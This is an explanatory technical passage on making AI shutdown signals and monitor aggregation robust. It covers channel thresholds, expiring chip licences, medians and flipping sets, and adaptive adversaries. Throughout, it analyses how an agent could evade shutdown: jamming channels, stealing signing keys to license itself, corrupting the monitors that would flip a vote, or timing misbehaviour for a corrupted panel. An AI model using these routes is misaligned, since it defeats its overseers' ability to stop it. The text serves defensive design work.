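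The number of channels needed depends on whether the receiver can reply. *Secure Message Transmission in the Presence of a Fully Generalised Adversary* (Dowden, 2018) gives the conditions as n > 3f for one-way channels and n > 2f for two-way channels, where one message in each direction is enough. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (Fujita, Koshiba and Yasunaga, 2021) gives the same conditions for adversaries that attack regardless of risk, and looser ones for adversaries that fear detection.

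The one-way method hides the message in a polynomial. Take f = 1 and four channels, and let the number 3 stand for "stop". All arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The console picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 5, and sends 3 + 5i on channel i, so the four channels carry 8, 2, 7 and 1. An adversary that reads the 8 on channel 1 learns nothing about the message, because each of the eleven possible messages would produce an 8 there for exactly one choice of the random number. If the adversary changes the 8 to a 6, the other three values still lie on the line 3 + 5i, and no other line passes through three of the four. The aggregator finds that line and takes its value at i = 0, which is 3.

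For larger f, the console uses a random polynomial of degree f instead of a line, so any f values are compatible with every possible message. The aggregator looks for a polynomial of degree at most f that fits at least 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 values it receives. At least f + 1 of those matching values are unaltered, and f + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree at most f, so the polynomial it finds must be the one the console used.

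With three channels and f = 1, the aggregator could detect that the values no longer lie on a line, but not which of them was false. Dowden shows that a cleverer one-way protocol would not help. Suppose 3f channels are divided into groups A, B and C, each of size f. Because the adversary might be reading C, what travels on C must be compatible with either of two messages, say "stop" and "carry on". If the console sends "stop", the adversary can replace the contents of B with what "carry on" would have put there. If the console sends "carry on", the adversary can replace the contents of A with what "stop" would have put there. The aggregator receives the same thing in both cases, so it cannot tell which message was sent.

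If an adversary can disrupt d of n channels and listen to l others, one-way transmission is possible exactly when n > 2d + l. Setting l = 0 gives the threshold for unsigned stop orders, so secrecy requires one extra channel for each one the adversary can overhear. Seven channels are enough for two disrupted and two overheard, or for one disrupted and four overheard.

Two-way communication needs f fewer channels because the aggregator can supply the secret that hides the order. In the protocol from *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission in Two Rounds* (Spini and Zémor, 2016), the aggregator first sends the console a batch of random strings, with one symbol of each string on each channel. The console can compute a number, called a mask, from each string, but the adversary sees too little of any string to work out its mask. The console adds a mask to the order and sends the sum on every channel.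 The adversary can read the sum but not the order, and the aggregator recovers the sum by majority vote.

The adversary may have altered the strings on the way, making the console's mask differ from the one the aggregator would compute. The console therefore sacrifices a few of the strings by publishing them exactly as they arrived. It also sends a short checksum of the string behind the mask, from which the adversary learns only about alterations it made itself. Because the same f channels are corrupted throughout, the aggregator learns enough about the alterations from the published strings to work out, using the checksum, how the string it needs was altered.

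That step depends on the adversary staying on the same channels. Dowden, like Desmedt and Wang, also assumes a static adversary, which chooses its channels before the protocol begins.

Without return channels, a designer still needs only 2f + 1 channels if a tiny chance of failure is acceptable. In a protocol by Desmedt and Wang, the console splits the message into 2f + 1 shares, so that any f + 1 shares reveal it but any f reveal nothing. Each share s travels on its own channel with 2f + 1 tags of the form a·s + b. Each tag has its own random numbers a and b, which are sent on a different channel for each tag. The aggregator accepts a share if at least f + 1 of its tags are correct. A genuine share on an honest channel always passes, because at least f + 1 channels deliver the right a and b. A false share can pass only if the adversary guesses how to alter a tag whose a and b it has never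 seen. If a can take 2⁶⁴ values, each guess has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right.

### Permission that expires

Every arrangement described so far fails if the adversary can block all the channels. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider an extreme case, in which a government wants to switch off AI chips that somebody else owns. The owner controls what information reaches the chips, so they can block any stop signal. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless the government renews it.

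Under an expiring permission, the aggregator keeps the agent running only while it holds a valid signed licence, so the operator can stop the agent by not renewing the licence. An agent that blocks all seven channels causes its own shutdown, so it must leave at least one open to keep running. The f + 1 threshold still applies, but it now protects against false shutdowns, since a renewal gets through as long as one channel works.

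*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences of this kind as a "pause button" for AI development. A regulator or treaty body would grant each chip a budget of computation. Once a chip had used up its budget, it would shut down or slow severely until it received a new licence over a network or on physical media.

The most detailed design is by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data, and keeps a counter of how many more operations it will allow. The counter starts at zero when the chip powers on. To raise it:

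1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, and adds a fixed amount to its counter.

Each operation then lowers the counter by one, and at zero the block stops working. Each licence is valid for only one nonce, so an attacker can't reuse an old licence. After 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about one in 10²⁵. The chip also holds no secret for an attacker to extract, since the key inside it is public.

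A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. An attacker has to get past the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, and the chip gives faulty results if some blocks still don't work. This is close to the k = 1 voting rule, because each block can stop the chip by itself. It also shares the weakness of k = 1, since a defective block can disable a chip with a valid licence. Petrie expects ordinary chip verification to keep that risk down.

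### Attacks on the licence

Three of the four attacks in the table cause the opposite error when the operator relies on an expiring licence instead of a signed stop order.

| Attack | Signed stop order | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| Block every channel | missed shutdown | false shutdown |
| Steal the signing key | false shutdown | missed shutdown |
| Destroy every copy of the signing key | missed shutdown | false shutdown |
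| Disable the device that checks signatures | missed shutdown | missed shutdown |

A stolen key is therefore much more useful to an agent that wants to keep running. It could issue itself unlimited valid licences, and all ten thousand blocks would accept them. A flaw in the signature scheme would have the same effect. The blocks fail independently only under attacks that have to defeat them one at a time, such as editing their circuits. Petrie suggests dividing the signing key among several parties who must cooperate, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing in blocks of other designs. One design uses no cryptography and instead shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority. Each licence has to reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. After a hundred monthly licences, an attacker who had seen them all would know at most half of the bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to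 forge another licence, which would take roughly a year at one guess per second.

Other attacks target the check rather than the key. An attacker might find a way to compute without using any of the blocks, disturb the blocks with a laser or a voltage spike while they check a licence, or plant a flaw when the chip is designed or made. Defences include auditing the layout, taking apart a sample of finished chips, and placing each block's security circuits next to the logic they control, so that editing one risks breaking the other.

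A designer can make jamming harder by issuing longer licences. Petrie suggests a validity of several days, to allow time to restore communication or carry licences in by hand. But a longer licence also delays every deliberate stop. If each licence lasts three days and the operator renews it daily, the agent survives an outage of up to two days, but it can also run for up to three days after the operator decides to stop it, whereas a stop order takes seconds. The delay may be longer in Petrie's design, because the counter tracks operations rather than time, so an idle chip keeps its allowance. A designer could use both methods, with signed stop orders for speed and an expiring licence in case the agent blocks them.

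A lapsed licence also need not shut a chip down completely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could still perform a basic set of permitted actions, which would make a false shutdown less harmful.

None of this hardware is ready to use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes on-chip metering of computation, including Petrie's blocks, as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. Ansari also compares the scattered blocks with the design of Petrie and colleagues, which puts a single supervising processor and the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. One case is easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks, but the processor inside it is a single point of failure.

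Petrie's design is meant to stop people who hold the chips. The main adversary is a secret project with about a billion dollars and expert hardware engineers, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The more ambitious goal is to stop a hostile state. An agent running on a chip has no laser or circuit-editing equipment, so it would find many physical attacks harder than these people would. It might find it easier to break into the computers that hold the signing key, or to give the authority no reason to withhold the next licence.

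## How far corrupted readings can move a mean, a trimmed mean or a median

An aggregator can count identical copies of a stop order, but honest monitors rarely send identical readings. Suppose all seven monitors in the running example are working properly and give the agent risk scores of 48, 49, 52, 53, 54, 55 and 60. An alarm sounds, and the agent stops, if the combined score is 50 or more. The aggregator might combine the scores in one of three common ways:

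- the mean, which is 53 here;
- a trimmed mean, which discards the g lowest and g highest scores and averages the rest (52.6 if g = 1);
- the median, or middle score, which is 53.

The mean, the trimmed mean and the median all trigger the alarm when no scores are corrupted. They differ in how many false scores it takes to prevent the alarm, and the usual statistical measure of robustness predicts that number poorly.

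### The breakdown point

The usual measure is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of inputs whose corruption can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and Donoho and Huber later gave it a simple form for finite samples. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, state that form for a rule T applied to a list x of n readings. In one dimension it is

(1/n) · min{k : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞},

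where x′ can be any list that differs from x in at most k readings.

The mean of seven readings has a breakdown point of 1/7. Changing one reading by D moves the mean by D/7, and nothing limits D.

A trimmed mean that discards the g highest and g lowest of n readings breaks down only when more than g are corrupted. Suppose at most g are corrupted and one of them survives the trimming. Then at most g − 1 of the readings discarded from the top are corrupted, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as high as the survivor. Likewise, at least one honest reading discarded from the bottom is at least as low. Every surviving corrupted reading therefore lies between two honest ones, and the average stays within the honest range. With g + 1 corrupted readings, the agent can make all of them arbitrarily large, and trimming removes only g of them. The breakdown point is (g + 1)/n, or 2/7 for seven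 readings and g = 1.

The median of seven is the trimmed mean with g = 3, so its breakdown point is 4/7.

Some sources, such as the lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), instead define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of bad readings that a rule can tolerate, which gives 0 for the mean and 3/7 for the median of seven readings. The two conventions converge as the number of readings grows, and authors often just say that the median has a breakdown point of 50 per cent. Authors also differ on whether the adversary replaces honest readings or only adds false ones. Replacement suits shutdown channels better, because the number of monitors is fixed and a corrupted monitor no longer sends its honest reading.

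If a rule's result shifts with its inputs, so that adding 10 to every reading adds 10 to the result, there is no limit to how far corrupting half the readings can move it. Suppose there were a limit, M, for corrupting four readings out of eight. Adding the same amount, greater than 2M, to each of eight honest readings gives a second list whose result is more than 2M from the first list's. A mixed list, with four readings from the first list and the other four from the second, differs from each list in only four readings. Its result would have to lie within M of both lists' results, which is impossible because they are more than 2M apart. The same kind of ambiguity about which half is honest prevents 2f channels from carrying an unsigned stop order reliably when f of them are corrupted.

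### How far the median moves before it breaks down

A median can move a good deal without breaking down. Suppose two of the seven monitors are corrupted. Six of the honest scores were at or below 55, the second-highest. Changing two scores leaves at least four at or below 55, so the median can't exceed 55. By the same reasoning, it can't fall below 49, the second-lowest. In general, k corrupted readings can move the median by at most k places in the honest order. Three corrupted monitors can move the median of seven to any value from 48 to 60, the lowest and highest honest scores, and four can move it to any value at all.

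The distance in points therefore depends on how much the honest monitors disagree. The University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) calculates this for many normally distributed readings with standard deviation σ. If a fraction ε of the readings is corrupted, the median stays below the honest readings' (1/2 + ε) quantile, apart from sampling error, which for small ε means a shift of at most about 2.5εσ. With σ = 4, corrupting 10 per cent of the monitors moves the median by at most about 1 point, 30 per cent by 3.4 points and 40 per cent by 5.1 points. This maximum shift grows without bound as ε approaches one half. The lecture also gives an error of order σ√ε for a trimmed mean when we know only that the honest readings' variance is at most σ². This is much larger than εσ when ε is small.

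*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) scores the harmfulness of medical answers by taking the median of five language models' scores. Two adversarial models can shift this median if both score too low or both score too high. If the three reliable models give 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, their median is 0.4, but two adversarial scores of 0 bring the median of all five down to 0.1. The paper overlooks this shift when it states that two adversarial models cannot corrupt the verdict because the result equals the median of the three reliable scores. That holds if one adversarial score is above the reliable median and the other is below it.

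A designer who trusts some monitors more than others can use a weighted median. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), a study of vehicles that warn each other about events on the road, proves that a weighted median stays within the honest range as long as attackers hold less than half the total weight. If each honest reporter has weight c_h and each attacker c_a, attackers can make up any share of the reporters below

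c_h / (c_h + c_a).

When each honest reporter carries twice the weight of an attacker, attackers must make up at least two-thirds of the reporters to move the weighted median arbitrarily far. That threshold falls to one-third if each attacker carries twice the weight of an honest reporter. Weights help against an agent only if it can't corrupt the most trusted monitors.

### The flipping set

A median within the honest range can still lead to the wrong decision if the alarm threshold is also within that range. Suppose the agent corrupts the monitors that would have reported 53 and 54, and makes both report 0. The scores are now 0, 0, 48, 49, 52, 55 and 60. The median is 49, so no alarm sounds and the agent keeps running. The median fell only four points, from 53 to 49, and the agent corrupted two monitors, fewer than the three the median can tolerate. The false scores don't have to look suspicious,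 because two reports of 49 would also have produced a median of 49.

A flipping set is a set of channels whose corruption is enough to change the final decision. In this example, any two of the five monitors with honest scores of 50 or more form a flipping set, and no single monitor does. The table compares the three rules when the corrupted monitors report 0, the lowest score allowed. The breakdown points are for unbounded readings.

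| Rule | Breakdown point | Honest result | Lowest result with one false score | Lowest result with two | Smallest flipping sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/7 | 53 | 44.4 | 36.6 | any one monitor |
| Trimmed mean, g = 1 | 2/7 | 52.6 | 51.2 | 40.4 | any two monitors |
| Median | 4/7 | 53 | 52 | 49 | any two of the five at 50 or more |

The median has twice the breakdown point of the trimmed mean, but two corrupted monitors can defeat either. The median's advantage is that only 10 of the 21 possible pairs can defeat it.

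Comparing a median with a threshold amounts to a majority vote. The median of seven scores is at least 50 exactly when at least four of the scores are, so each monitor's score counts only as a vote to stop or carry on. The number of monitors the agent must corrupt to flip the decision therefore depends only on how the honest votes divide.

| Honest scores of 50 or more | Decision without corruption | Size of smallest flipping set |
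|---|---|---|
| 7 | stop | 4 |
| 6 | stop | 3 |
| 5 | stop | 2 |
| 4 | stop | 1 |
| 3 | carry on | 1 |
| 2 | carry on | 2 |
| 1 | carry on | 3 |
| 0 | carry on | 4 |

With three monitors corrupted, the median of seven is thus certain to give the right decision only if all seven monitors' honest scores would fall on the same side of the threshold. Stop orders always meet this condition, because the honest channels either all carry the order or all carry nothing, so 2f + 1 channels were enough for them. Monitors are most likely to disagree when the agent's behaviour is ambiguous, and a well-informed agent could deliberately keep it ambiguous.

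The designer could require three high scores instead of four. The agent in the example would then have to corrupt three monitors to prevent the alarm, but lowering the voting threshold always makes false alarms easier to cause.

Researchers in other fields have defined similar measures. Ylvisaker's *Test Resistance* (1977) defined separate measures of a statistical test's resistance to acceptance and to rejection, much as a shutdown system needs separate figures for missed and false shutdowns. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies developers who train a model on benchmark data to raise its leaderboard rank. When the leaderboard ranks models by median score, a model's "median deficit" is the number of additional datasets on which it must match the best rival's median to raise its own median to that level. With seven datasets, the deficit is four minus the number on which the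 model already matches the rival's median, the same count as for a false alarm. The deficit also shows how protected channels help, because a developer who can't alter enough of the scores can't raise the model's median to the rival's, however much they change the others.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) concerns the share of a dataset that an economist would have to drop to reverse a conclusion, such as the sign of an effect. For a median, a designer can find the smallest set of points that would do this by counting. For a more complicated estimate, the designer might have to search through the possible sets, and there are more than a billion ways to drop 4 data points out of 400.

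### Why adding monitors may not help

Adding monitors doesn't necessarily make the flipping set a larger share of the total. Suppose thousands of monitors give honest scores that are normally distributed with mean 53 and standard deviation 4. About 77 per cent of the scores are then 50 or more. To bring that share below half, the agent has to corrupt about 27 per cent of the monitors, however many there are.

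*Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) argues that an adversary can push an ambiguous decision across its threshold without capturing a majority of voters. If a share 1/2 + γ of honest votes supports a decision, an adversary that targets its supporters can reverse it by corrupting slightly more than a share γ of all voters. A larger panel reduces sampling error, which makes the right decision more likely when the corrupted share is below that limit and the wrong decision more likely when it is above.

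If corruption struck monitors at random, it would have to reach about 35 per cent of them to change the decision in this example, because some of the corrupted monitors would have voted to carry on anyway. A designer who estimates f from random failures therefore overestimates how much corruption it takes to change the decision when the agent chooses its targets after seeing the scores.

### Scores with limits and yes/no votes

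The breakdown point is even less informative when readings have limits. Risk scores here run from 0 to 100, so no false score can push the result to infinity. The 2003 lecture notes point out that, by their definition, any estimate confined to a bounded range trivially has a breakdown point of 1. The mean of seven risk scores would then have the highest possible breakdown point, even though one corrupted monitor can stop the alarm from going off. An aggregator that ignored the monitors and always returned 50 would have the same breakdown point. Davies and Gather's definition requires that estimates can be arbitrarily far apart, which avoids this result but means the definition doesn't apply to bounded scores.

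A public rating system for AI agents illustrates the problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a blockchain system in which an agent's reputation is the mean of its ratings. The only limit on a rating was 10³⁸, so a single entry could move the mean to almost any value. Capping the ratings would stop that attack but would not protect a decision based on the score. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, and the highest rating allowed is v, raising the mean to a threshold τ takes

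n(τ − m) / (v − τ)

extra ratings of v, rounded up. With a threshold of 90, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one extra maximal rating. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

The result of a yes/no vote can only be right or wrong, so the margin of the honest vote matters rather than the size of the error. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) offers a measure for bounded results. Its "empirical breakdown function" gives the smallest fraction of corrupted votes that can shift the consensus by at least a chosen distance δ. A designer who sets δ to the distance between the honest result and the threshold gets a figure close to the size of the smallest flipping set.

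### Banks with a stake in a trimmed mean

Libor and Euribor, two benchmark interest rates, were trimmed means of rates submitted daily by panels of banks. Libor banks stated the rate at which they could borrow, and Euribor banks estimated the rate at which one sound bank would lend to another. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on these benchmarks, and many of the banks held such contracts themselves, which gave them a stake in the result. In 2008, Deutsche Bank calculated that it could gain or lose €68 million for each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) that the rates moved. In 2012, US regulators fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting.

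Both benchmarks discarded the highest and lowest submissions and averaged the rest. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) shows that a single bank could still affect the rate, contrary to a common belief. Its example uses the seven submissions for Australian dollar Libor on 29 June 2012: 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 per cent. Discarding the lowest and highest leaves an average of 4.004 per cent. If the bank that submitted 3.90 had submitted 4.03 instead, the calculation would have discarded 3.99 and kept one of the two submissions of 4.03, raising the average by 0.8 basis points to 4.012 per cent.

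To measure how much influence the banks had in general, Eisl and colleagues took the submissions for three-month rates on nearly 1,900 days between January 2005 and June 2012. For each day they raised the lowest one, two or three submissions to match the highest, then recalculated the rate using the actual trimmed mean and three alternatives: a plain mean, a median, and a random choice among the submissions left after trimming. The table gives the average change in basis points for one, two and three lying banks, and the size of each panel at the end of the period.

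| Rule | Australian dollar Libor (7 banks) | US dollar Libor (18 banks) | Euribor (43 banks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.46 / 2.47 / 3.28 | 0.74 / 1.34 / 1.88 | 0.37 / 0.68 / 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 / 2.42 / 3.47 | 0.45 / 0.95 / 1.50 | 0.17 / 0.35 / 0.54 |
| Random choice | 1.11 / 2.43 / 3.48 | 0.49 / 0.98 / 1.46 | 0.18 / 0.37 / 0.54 |
| Median | 0.98 / 2.13 / 3.82 | 0.27 / 0.66 / 1.14 | 0.08 / 0.18 / 0.27 |

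In the two larger panels, a median would have cut one lying bank's influence by about 40 to 50 per cent compared with the trimmed mean. The random choice made the outcome less predictable but left the average influence about the same.

In the smallest panel, the median did worst against three colluding banks, even though three out of seven is below its breakdown point. When the three lowest submissions are raised to match the highest, four submissions tie at the top, so the median of seven becomes the highest honest submission. The plain mean did best because the four honest submissions still pulled it down. This ranking depends on the colluding banks never going above the highest honest submission. If the honest submissions were near 4 per cent, three submissions of 50 per cent would push both the mean and the trimmed mean above 20 per cent, while the median would still be the highest honest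 submission.

Panel size seems to have mattered more than the choice of rule. Three lying banks moved the trimmed mean more than six times as far in the Australian dollar panel as in the Euribor panel. The panels differed in currency and in the question they answered, so size may not explain the whole gap. But Euribor submissions were more spread out on average, which should have given liars more room to move the result. The comparison also holds the number of lying banks at three, and a larger panel would help much less against an adversary that can corrupt a fixed share of it.

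False submissions could move Libor further when the banks disagreed more, as expected from the limits on the median. When submissions spread out during the financial crisis, the potential effect of three lying banks on US dollar Libor rose from 0.16 to 2.15 basis points. Disagreement also hid manipulation, because individual banks changed rank so much from day to day that Eisl and colleagues thought it virtually impossible to detect a false submission from the numbers alone. Investigators relied on emails and telephone calls instead. The table shows potential influence because nobody knows how many of the original submissions were honest.

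### Monitors that send several numbers

A monitor may report several scores, such as one each for deception, unauthorised access and attempts at self-copying. Taking the median of each score separately, which is the simplest approach, can hide problems even when every monitor is honest. Suppose three monitors each detect a different problem and report (90, 10, 10), (10, 90, 10) and (10, 10, 90). The separate medians are (10, 10, 10), so none of the three problems shows up in the combined result.

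The Tukey median treats each monitor's scores as a single point in space. The depth of a location is the smallest share of these points that any line through it (or plane, in three dimensions) leaves on one side. The Tukey median is the deepest location. With one score per monitor, it is the ordinary median.

Robustness suffers as the number of scores, d, grows. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, proved that the breakdown point of the Tukey median is at least 1/(d + 1), and can be as high as 1/3 if the honest readings are symmetric around a centre. Davies and Gather give an example of why a breakdown point of one half may be unattainable. Suppose a third of the readings lie at each corner of an equilateral triangle. Any rule that doesn't depend on the choice of axes or scales must return the triangle's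 centre. If the adversary moves the readings at one corner far away, the rule's output must move with them, so its breakdown point is at most 1/3.

The 1/3 figure for symmetric readings assumes that the adversary can only add points. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) shows that the breakdown point falls to 1/4 in three or more dimensions if the adversary can also replace honest readings, as a corrupted monitor does. In the paper's example, a quarter of the readings lie at each corner of a flat square. Moving one corner far above the square produces a tall pyramid in which every point has a depth of 1/4, so points near the top are as good a Tukey median as any other. Looking instead for the symmetric distribution closest to the data raises the breakdown point to 1/2, but only if the honest readings are symmetric. It is usually simpler to have each monitor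 combine its own scores into one number before sending it.

### Sensors that measure different parts of a system

The number of corrupted sensors a system can tolerate depends on what the sensors measure. Suppose an agent runs on two groups of servers, A and B. Three power meters measure A, three measure B, and one measures the total. If two of the meters on A show a low load, while the third meter on A and the total meter indicate a high one, either the two low meters are corrupted or the other two are. The readings from B are consistent with both explanations. So these seven meters tolerate only one corrupted meter, whereas seven that all measured the same load would tolerate three.

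Control engineers call the general condition 2q-observability, where q is the number of corrupted sensors (f here). It requires that the remaining sensors still determine the complete state of the system after any 2f are removed. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Mo and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof by Fawzi and others that this is necessary and sufficient for exact recovery when the sensors are free of noise. If the remaining sensors could not distinguish two states, the adversary could make half of the 2f removed sensors support the false state while the other half supported the true one. When all the sensors measure the same quantity, one remaining sensor is enough, which gives n ≥ 2f + 1. For two unknown loads, a designer could improve on the arrangement above by having each meter measure a different mixture of the two, so that any two meters determine both. Seven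 meters would then tolerate two corrupted ones.

When noisy sensors all measure the same thing, one way to combine them is to average each sensor's readings over time and then take a trimmed mean across the sensors. Ren and colleagues found that no other rule makes the worst-case chance of a large error shrink faster as readings accumulate.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) describes two methods that can recover a system's state even when more than half the sensors are corrupted. In one test, four of six sensors are corrupted, and the state consists of four numbers that change according to known equations. Each sensor's readings over four time steps are enough to calculate a complete state. The two honest sensors give the same state, and the four corrupted ones give four different states, so the method picks the one that appears twice.

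This works only because the false readings disagree with one another. The adversary could instead invent a false starting state, simulate the system from there, and have all four corrupted sensors report what they would have measured. Four sensors would then agree on the false state and only two on the true one. Liu's other method checks whether each candidate state changes over time as the equations require, but a simulated state passes that check too. Liu gives a condition that guarantees the matching method will succeed, but it can't hold when half or more of the sensors are corrupted, because they can then produce at least as many matching results as the uncorrupted ones.

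Liu considers a coordinated lie very hard to produce, because the adversary would have to know the system's equations and solve for the right false readings. Ren and colleagues assume that the attacker does know the equations, because they hold that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Their assumption seems safer when the agent may be able to read the documentation of its own monitoring system. Like Liu, however, they assume that the same sensors stay corrupted throughout. They warn that if the corrupted set changes over time, their estimator and the earlier ones they review can have arbitrarily large errors.

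## Adversaries that choose which channels to corrupt and when

The bounds so far limit how many channels an adversary can corrupt. Within that limit, an agent may still gain by picking the most useful channels, by waiting to see what happens before it picks, or by giving up one channel to take another.

Distributed computing researchers classify adversaries by when they choose which channels to corrupt. A static adversary must choose before the protocol runs. An adaptive adversary can choose during the run, using what it has seen, but every channel it corrupts counts towards the limit f for the rest of the run. A mobile adversary can release channels and corrupt others, as long as it holds at most f at any moment, so over a long run it may corrupt each channel at some point.

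Any kind of adversary may also be rushing, meaning that it sees the honest messages in each round before it sends its own. A rushing adversary that has corrupted one monitor can read the other six risk scores and then report the lowest score the aggregator won't discard as an outlier. A designer can remove this advantage by having all the monitors encrypt their scores and release the keys only after every score has arrived.

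### What a worst-case bound already covers

An adversary gains nothing by waiting to choose which channels to corrupt when the aggregation rule is deterministic and has a worst-case guarantee. Suppose an adaptive adversary could defeat such a rule by corrupting channels 2, 5 and 6 at different times. A static adversary could corrupt the same three at the start, let each work normally until the time the adaptive adversary would have corrupted it, and then behave identically. A proof that covers every set of three channels therefore also covers the adaptive adversary. Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025), in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary*, note this equivalence for corrupted parties, and Fischer and Parter (2025), in *All-to-All Communication with Mobile Edge Adversary*, note it for corrupted channels. So a majority vote over seven stop-order channels gives the correct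 result despite any three corruptions, however the agent picks them, and agreement without signatures still needs n > 3f.

The equivalence covers what a rule guarantees but not how often it succeeds. In the earlier example with the median of seven risk scores, 10 of the 21 pairs of corrupted monitors could stop the alarm. An agent that picks a pair at random therefore stops it 48 per cent of the time, while one that sees the scores first always does.

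### Selecting monitors at random

Schemes that rely on random selection can fail completely against an adaptive adversary. Suppose an operator owns 100 monitors but can afford to run only seven at a time, so the aggregator draws seven at random and follows the majority. If the agent corrupted ten of the 100 before the draw, the chance that at least four of the seven are corrupted is

Σ C(10, k) · C(90, 7 − k) / C(100, 7), summed over k = 4 to 7,

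where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This comes to about 25.7 million draws out of 16 billion, or 0.16 per cent. But an agent that sees the draw and can corrupt monitors afterwards needs only four corruptions, all among the selected seven. If all 100 monitors voted, it would need about fifty.

Even an agent limited to its original ten corrupted monitors can wait until they form a majority of the panel. If the operator draws a new panel every hour, this happens about once every 26 days on average, and more likely than not within the first 18 days. An agent that can tell when it has a majority can misbehave only during that hour. A panel of 21 would prevent this, because a majority would require eleven corrupted monitors and the agent has only ten.

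If examining the readings takes the most resources, the designer can instead have all 100 monitors record the agent's behaviour and send in their recordings before the aggregator draws seven to examine closely. The agent then has to choose which ten monitors to corrupt before the draw, so the 0.16 per cent applies again, whichever ten it chooses and whatever it saw first. This works only if the agent cannot predict the draw or alter a recording after it arrives.

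Randomised agreement protocols face a similar difficulty. A deterministic protocol that tolerates f corrupt parties needs f + 1 rounds, so parties use randomness to agree faster. Against a static adversary, randomised protocols need only about log n rounds, even when nearly a third of the n parties are corrupt. Dufoulon and Pandurangan cite a proof that an adaptive, rushing adversary can force any protocol to take at least on the order of f/√(n log n) rounds, even if the parties it corrupts can only crash.

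Their own protocol comes close to that limit when f is around √n. It relies on a shared coin, for which each party announces +1 or −1 at random and everyone takes the sign of the total. With 100 parties, the total is typically about ten away from zero, so a few liars often can't change its sign. Dufoulon and Pandurangan prove that the coin works with up to ½√n liars, which is five out of 100. If the adversary had to pick its five in advance, the honest parties would be certain to see the same result in about 61 per cent of rounds. If it picks them after seeing the announcements, the figure falls to about 32 per cent, because it can switch five votes from the winning side to the other. Either figure is high enough for a protocol that can try again. The parties can still reach agreement with up to 33 liars, so adaptivity here slows the protocol without reducing the number of liars it can tolerate.

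Fischer and Parter found a similar trade-off for channels, with an adversary that can corrupt a share of each party's channels and change which ones it corrupts every round. If the adversary must choose its channels in advance, a randomised method can deliver every message in a constant number of rounds, even when the corrupted share is a small constant. Against an adaptive adversary, their randomised method is as fast but tolerates a share that shrinks as the network grows. A deterministic method tolerates a constant share but takes about log n rounds.

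### Whether it helps to see the data first

Statisticians draw a similar distinction. An oblivious adversary must commit to its corruptions before anyone collects the data, whereas an adaptive one sees the data first. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2026) prove that the two are equivalent if the statistician can collect more data. That condition makes their result compatible with other recent work, which found tasks on which the adaptive adversary is strictly stronger.

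*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that flips a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. An oblivious adversary can bias the coin, but this barely changes the chance of acceptance. An adaptive adversary, which sees the flips, can always make the program accept by changing at most 50 of them.

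The remedy is the same as for the monitors. The statistician collects a much larger sample, lets the adversary finish corrupting it, and then runs the program on a random part of it. Blanc and Valiant prove that this works for any procedure and for all the usual kinds of corruption. If the procedure uses n readings, the larger sample needs on the order of

n⁴ (ln v)² / δ⁴

readings. Here δ is the difference in success probability that the statistician will accept, and v is the number of values that any one reading could take after corruption. For seven yes/no readings and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 11.5 million, before multiplying by a constant it leaves out. That is enough for any procedure at all, and a majority vote needs far fewer, as the panel drawn from 100 recordings shows.

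When the sample size is fixed, the adaptive adversary regains its advantage. In one of Blanc and Valiant's examples, the task is to roughly estimate the size of a set from random draws. If the set may contain up to a million items, about a thousand draws are enough (ignoring logarithmic factors), because the size can be estimated from the number of repeated items. An oblivious adversary that suppresses some of the items does little harm. An adaptive adversary can delete the few repeats, and the statistician then needs on the order of a million draws.

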